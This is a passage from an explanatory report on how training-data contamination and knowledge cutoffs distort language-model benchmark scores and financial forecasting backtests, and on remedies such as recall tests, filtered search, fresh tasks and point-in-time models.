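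The 47 models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and newer models may differ more from one another. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four recent base models (models before post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test, in order and with their solutions, and repeated a spelling mistake from the original. This is far stronger evidence that the model had seen the test than a drop in scores, because those questions were not in the prompt. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

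ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This correction, which cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, is too harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them. If the search found every leaked question, ERNIE's average without leakage is between 68.6% and 85.2%. The other three models scored between 75% and 79% after the same correction, so ERNIE's true rank is unknown.

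### Private tests, new tasks and open data

A tester who can't wait for enough new tasks can use private ones to avoid public copies. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI now recommends, draws partly on private code. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, and Roberts and colleagues expect the protection to be temporary and expensive to maintain. Testing a model through a company's API also sends the company the questions, so the tester should check whether the company may train on them.

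Labeling a benchmark so that developers can exclude it from training data is not enough to keep it out. The files of BIG-bench, an older collection of tests, contained a special marker for this purpose, but parts of the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

Newly written tasks offer the best protection against the model having seen them by the day of the test, whatever its cutoff. They cost more, and a small set may differ in difficulty from the benchmark it replaces. Xiao and Cheng found a correlation of 0.972 between rankings on original questions and on newly generated ones, slightly lower than for reworded questions, as one would expect from a different set of items. New tasks are therefore a practical way to check a ranking, but their scores aren't directly comparable with older results.

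If the training data are public, the tester can search them for the tasks. This can prove that a task was there, but a search for matching word sequences misses paraphrases and translations. Finding a task also doesn't show that it raised the score. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares matched versions of a model trained with and without the benchmark material found in the data. Removing that material clearly lowered some scores, including those on the reading test DROP, but on a set of LeetCode problems the model scored close to zero either way.

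The loss of memorized answers may not explain the whole decline in score, even on DROP. The developers removed more than 60,000 training examples related to that benchmark, including its legitimate practice questions, so the model also trained on fewer examples of that kind of task.

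## Testing forecasts on events that have already happened

In a backtest, a model forecasts events whose outcomes the tester already knows, such as last year's elections or share prices. Backtests depend more than any other kind of test on where the model's knowledge ends, because a model that has learned an outcome can recall it instead of forecasting it. Thousands of articles report the outcome of a major event, while a benchmark solution may appear on only a few obscure pages.

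Testers accept this risk because testing on future events is slow. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about the future can take weeks or months to resolve, and that nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions because the available information keeps changing. Testers can score a backtest at once and rerun it on every new model.

The model may already have the event's outcome in its parameters, or a search tool may find it during the test.

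### How much hindsight helps

Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer FinDendro's questions as if it were the day before each month began. GPT-5 chose the right value for 83% of the facts inside its measured knowledge window and 39% of those after it. It labeled 99% of its answers inside the window as predictions, so a tester who scored only that period would have mistaken memory for exceptional forecasting.

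The gap was smaller on the news and prediction-market questions from Chi and colleagues. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all questions right but only 52.7% of those that opened after its cutoff. The later questions may also have been harder.

Search made a larger difference. The six models in that test averaged 58.7% without search and 68.8% when they could search an archive of articles published before the forecast date. When they could search the live web, which already contained the outcomes, they averaged 88.8%.

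Trading performance can also decline after the cutoff. Jia cites an audit in which the Sharpe ratios of five trading systems built on language models fell by 51% to 62%. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return.

A model can use hindsight without remembering the exact outcome. Jia gave models economic data labeled with a date 66 months away from the true one and asked for market forecasts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more pessimistic when the false date fell in a crisis. The gap in the share of pessimistic forecasts between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by false date than by true date. The model seems to have associated dates such as late 2008 with falling markets, whatever the data showed.

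### A test for recall inside a forecast

A drop in scores at the cutoff could be because the model remembers earlier events or because the questions about them are easier. To distinguish these explanations, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, compare forecasts for the same period about events the model seems to remember and events it doesn't.

The main example is Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Later articles described the loan and the jump together. If a model is given the original headline and classifies the news as good for the share price, its answer may be based on the headline or on those later articles.

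The test first measures recall. The researchers give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The probabilities of the first two answers add up to a score:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, so the propensity was almost 1. If it had given "unknown" a probability of 0.9, the propensity would have been 0.1.

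The researchers then show the model the headline and ask whether the news is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They fit

next-day return = b₁ × signal + b₂ × propensity + b₃ × (signal × propensity)

with a separate constant for each company and each day. If the model only interprets headlines, its signal should work equally well on days it remembers and days it doesn't, and b₃ should be zero. A positive b₃ suggests that memory is helping.

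On 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, b₁ was 0.141 percentage points and b₃ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. Moving the signal up one step, from neutral to good, was therefore associated with a return 0.141 points higher when the model recalled nothing and 0.303 points higher when it was certain of the direction. In 2024, after the declared cutoff, the propensity stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 recall queries.

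A high propensity shows that the model commits to a direction, which may be wrong. The recall query alone predicted returns, so some of the memory is real. But moving from no recall to complete certainty of "up" was associated with a return only 0.26 points higher, in a sample where daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If the model had remembered the direction each time, the difference would have been several times as large, so many of its confident answers must have been guesses.

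A positive b₃ could have another cause. The propensity averaged 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing widely. If headlines move prices more at such times, the signal will work better on high-propensity days even without help from memory. The daily constants remove the market's average return but not a change in how strongly prices react to news.

The signal also predicted returns better in 2024 (0.436 points per step) than before the cutoff (0.21 points on average). Comparing the two periods would have shown no sign of look-ahead bias, which is a good reason to test for recall within one period. The 2024 result shows that the model could get useful information from headlines without knowing what happened next.

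Gao and colleagues got a weaker result when the model used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment spending (t = 2.01). The propensity was below 0.2 in 96% of those cases, so there was little recall to detect. The bias can therefore differ a lot between tasks, even for the same model.

The test needs token probabilities for only the first word of a reply, and some commercial APIs provide them. If an API doesn't, a tester can ask the recall question 20 times and count the answers, as Jia does.

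### Remembering an outcome without using it

Li and colleagues compared earnings forecasts from before and after the boundaries they had measured with FinCutBench. They used the same 50 US companies as in their earnings-recall test, but added each company's latest financial results and its own guidance to the prompt, all from before the quarter began.

The table gives forecast errors in hundredths of a percent of the share price. "Net" is the change minus the change for the old control model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same questions.

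| Model | Recall, before and after | Net change in recall | Forecast error, before and after | Net change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3%, 31.3% | −46.7 points | 13.8, 30.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.7%, 25.3% | −16.3 points | 14.2, 31.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.7%, 13.7% | −3.0 points | 16.1, 31.0 | −3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.3%, 29.7% | −0.7 points | 16.2, 31.9 | −1.9 |

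Forecast errors roughly doubled for all four models, but they grew slightly more for the control, which could not have had access to any of the results. The later quarters were harder to forecast. None of the net changes was statistically significant with either the first prompt or a second one that stressed accuracy.

For dates before its boundary, Sol could state most of these earnings, yet its forecasts were only a little better than Haiku's. When given documents, Sol apparently based its forecasts mostly on them. Jia found a similar result in Llama 3.1 70B, which could name market outcomes up to its boundary, but whose forecasts for crisis months weren't significantly more pessimistic when the prompt revealed the date.

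This doesn't show that earnings backtests are safe. With only 50 companies, a modest bias could go unnoticed, and one secondary measure suggests there may be one. The share of Luna's forecasts within the allowed error fell 12.3 points more than the control's (p = 0.04, before correcting for the number of tests).

In another test, the models sorted 30 assets into thirds by expected return for the coming month. The score was the correlation between this ranking and the actual returns, so random guessing would average 0. On US assets, the four models' average score fell from 0.05 above the control before their boundaries to 0.28 below it afterward, a drop of 0.33 (p = 0.005). On Chinese assets, the drop was only 0.05 (p = 0.25).

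Lost memory of the outcomes can't explain most of the US fall. A model without that memory should do about as well as the control, which never had it, but these models did much worse. Losing their earlier lead over the control accounts for only 0.05 of the fall. For three of the four models, the later period was the same three months, July to September 2026, so unusual market conditions in those months could have worsened all three results.

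The boundary therefore shows which forecasts could have used memory. A tester needs to run something like the recall test with the actual forecasting prompt to find out whether they did.

### Starting after a measured boundary

The simplest remedy is to test only on events that happened after the model's boundary, with a margin like the one for benchmark tasks. Each model needs its own starting date. Jia first treated February 2025 onward as "post-cutoff" for every model because one reference model had a January 2025 cutoff, but the measured boundaries of five models fell inside that period.

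This label can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 named the correct year for undated economic data 69% of the time, but only 38% of the time when the test was limited to months after its own boundary. All eight of its valid answers for earlier months were right, so the higher score partly reflected memory rather than skill at dating unfamiliar data.

As with benchmarks, the knowledge boundary for a forecasting test has to be measured on a similar task. Qian and colleagues put the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of exact figures in mid-2021, but Gao and colleagues found that the model still committed to answers about which way share prices moved in 2022 and 2023. A stock-forecasting test that started in July 2021 would therefore include about two and a half years of price movements that the model might recall.

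The cost of this remedy is a short test period. If a strategy's returns are independent from day to day, its t-statistic is roughly

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would consider good, needs almost four years to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The cautious window for GPT-6 Astra starts in September 2026, so a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 to reach that threshold by the end of November.

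Testing a model with questions about many separate events gives a result sooner than testing it with a single trading strategy. But if those events all depend on the same election or market crash, there are far fewer independent observations than questions.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet removes both leaks, since neither the parameters nor the web can contain the outcome. This is the best evidence of forecasting skill, and it works even if nobody knows the model's boundary. The tester only has to make sure that the outcome hasn't been published anywhere, even in a local newspaper. A decision that a company has already made but won't announce until next week can still be used.

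Testing forecasts on future events requires waiting for the outcomes, and models tested at different times face different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in forecast scores. A new model can't forecast last spring's questions under the same conditions as an older model did, so a fair comparison requires both models to answer the same new questions.

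### Filtering what search returns

If a model is allowed to search during a backtest, the tester has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Most search engines can filter by date, but they rely on the date attached to a page. As Murphy explains, a page with an early date may have been updated since.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about later events gets through search filters. Four models answered 300 questions about events that resolved between March and September 2026. One condition filtered search results only by date. Another added a second language model that read each result and removed any that mentioned later events. This second model didn't see the question, so it couldn't select results by whether they helped answer it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would average 34.

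| Model | No search | Date and content filters | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test, the best of 27 model configurations scored only 11 points above the worst, so a difference in filtering could easily reverse a ranking.

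Some of those 13 to 16 points reflect useful evidence rather than leaks. The content filter kept 40% to 43% of the results, and those it removed included schedules and predictions that a forecaster could legitimately have read at the time. In one case it mistakenly dropped a page from September 2025 as later than a cutoff in April 2026.

To check for remaining leaks, Ma and colleagues took 10,000 results that had passed both filters and had GPT-6.1 Sol look for facts from after the cutoff. It flagged 137, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other results. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a leak rate of about 0.3% among those other results, so the true overall rate could be close to 1.7%.

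A leak rate of 1.37% per result can affect a larger share of forecasts, because a model reads several results before each forecast. In the four-model comparison, about seven results per forecast passed the filters. That gives an average of 7 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.1 leaked results per forecast, so up to one forecast in ten could include a leak. The share is smaller if the leaks are concentrated in a few questions.

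Murphy's system uses more safeguards against leaks but has a similar leak rate. It combines a date filter with a language model that checks each page, limits data tools to observations from before the forecast date, and blocks web addresses that could show how a question was resolved. An audit by another model still flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results. One run over 400 questions, with five attempts at each, costs about $250.

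Filtering pages by date can't prevent leaks if the question has the wrong resolution date. OracleProto asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, set 8 June as the resolution date, and allowed pages up to 7 June, but a report published on 7 June already named all three. GPT-5.3 Codex was right in every attempt when it found that report and wrong in every attempt when it didn't search. Testers should base the cutoff on the first public report of an outcome instead of the official resolution date.

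Filtering search results also doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. Filtered search is therefore useful only if the test window starts after the model's knowledge boundary, or if the model never saw the outcomes.

### Models trained only on older text

Point-in-time models can provide a long test period, because testers can use a different model for each year. Yan and colleagues built the twelve DatedGPT models for this purpose. Pretraining each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a data-center chip, or roughly 24,000 hours in total.

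Post-training could have reintroduced newer facts, because a modern language model wrote the example questions and answers. Yan and colleagues allowed those examples to contain only words from a source document from the right year, plus common function words such as "and" or "they". A program rejected any example that broke this rule.

They then had the models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. The model with a 2013 cutoff classified the 2014 headlines, the model with a 2014 cutoff classified the 2015 headlines, and so on. A portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold those with bad news had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the newest model classified the headlines from every year, including years it had trained on, the ratio rose to 3.65.

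That difference of 0.45 is a useful estimate of the look-ahead bias, but part of it could be due to the newer model being better. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points of return for each standard deviation of the difference between the two models' signals (t = 10.65). This shows that the newer model's signal adds information, but a second imperfect classifier can do that without having seen the future, because it makes different mistakes from the first. Repeating the calculation with two older models, neither trained on the year in question, would show how much of the premium comes from these different mistakes.

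Qian and colleagues tested eleven models from three point-in-time families, including the 2014 version of DatedGPT, on FinDendro's economic and financial facts. The models often chose the first option whatever the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the candidate values. All the scores before and after the models' cutoffs were between 25% and 29%, and guessing gives about 27%. DatedGPT scored 29% before its cutoff and 25% after, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.8 points.

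These results are consistent because the tasks require different abilities. Classifying a headline as good or bad news requires some language skill but little memory for figures, and DatedGPT did almost as well on it as a Llama model more than twice its size. The FinDendro questions require exact values, which models this small seem not to have learned even for the period their training data covers.

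Such a model can still be used for headlines despite its near-chance scores. But FinDendro can't confirm its cutoff, because scores that are already near chance before the date can't drop much after it. The scores also suggest that the model would do poorly on questions that need broad background knowledge, such as whether a government will fall.

A point-in-time model is probably the best way to test many past years when the task is narrow and the prompt supplies the text. If the forecasts need a strong general model, the tester still has to either use events from a short window after the boundary or wait for new ones.
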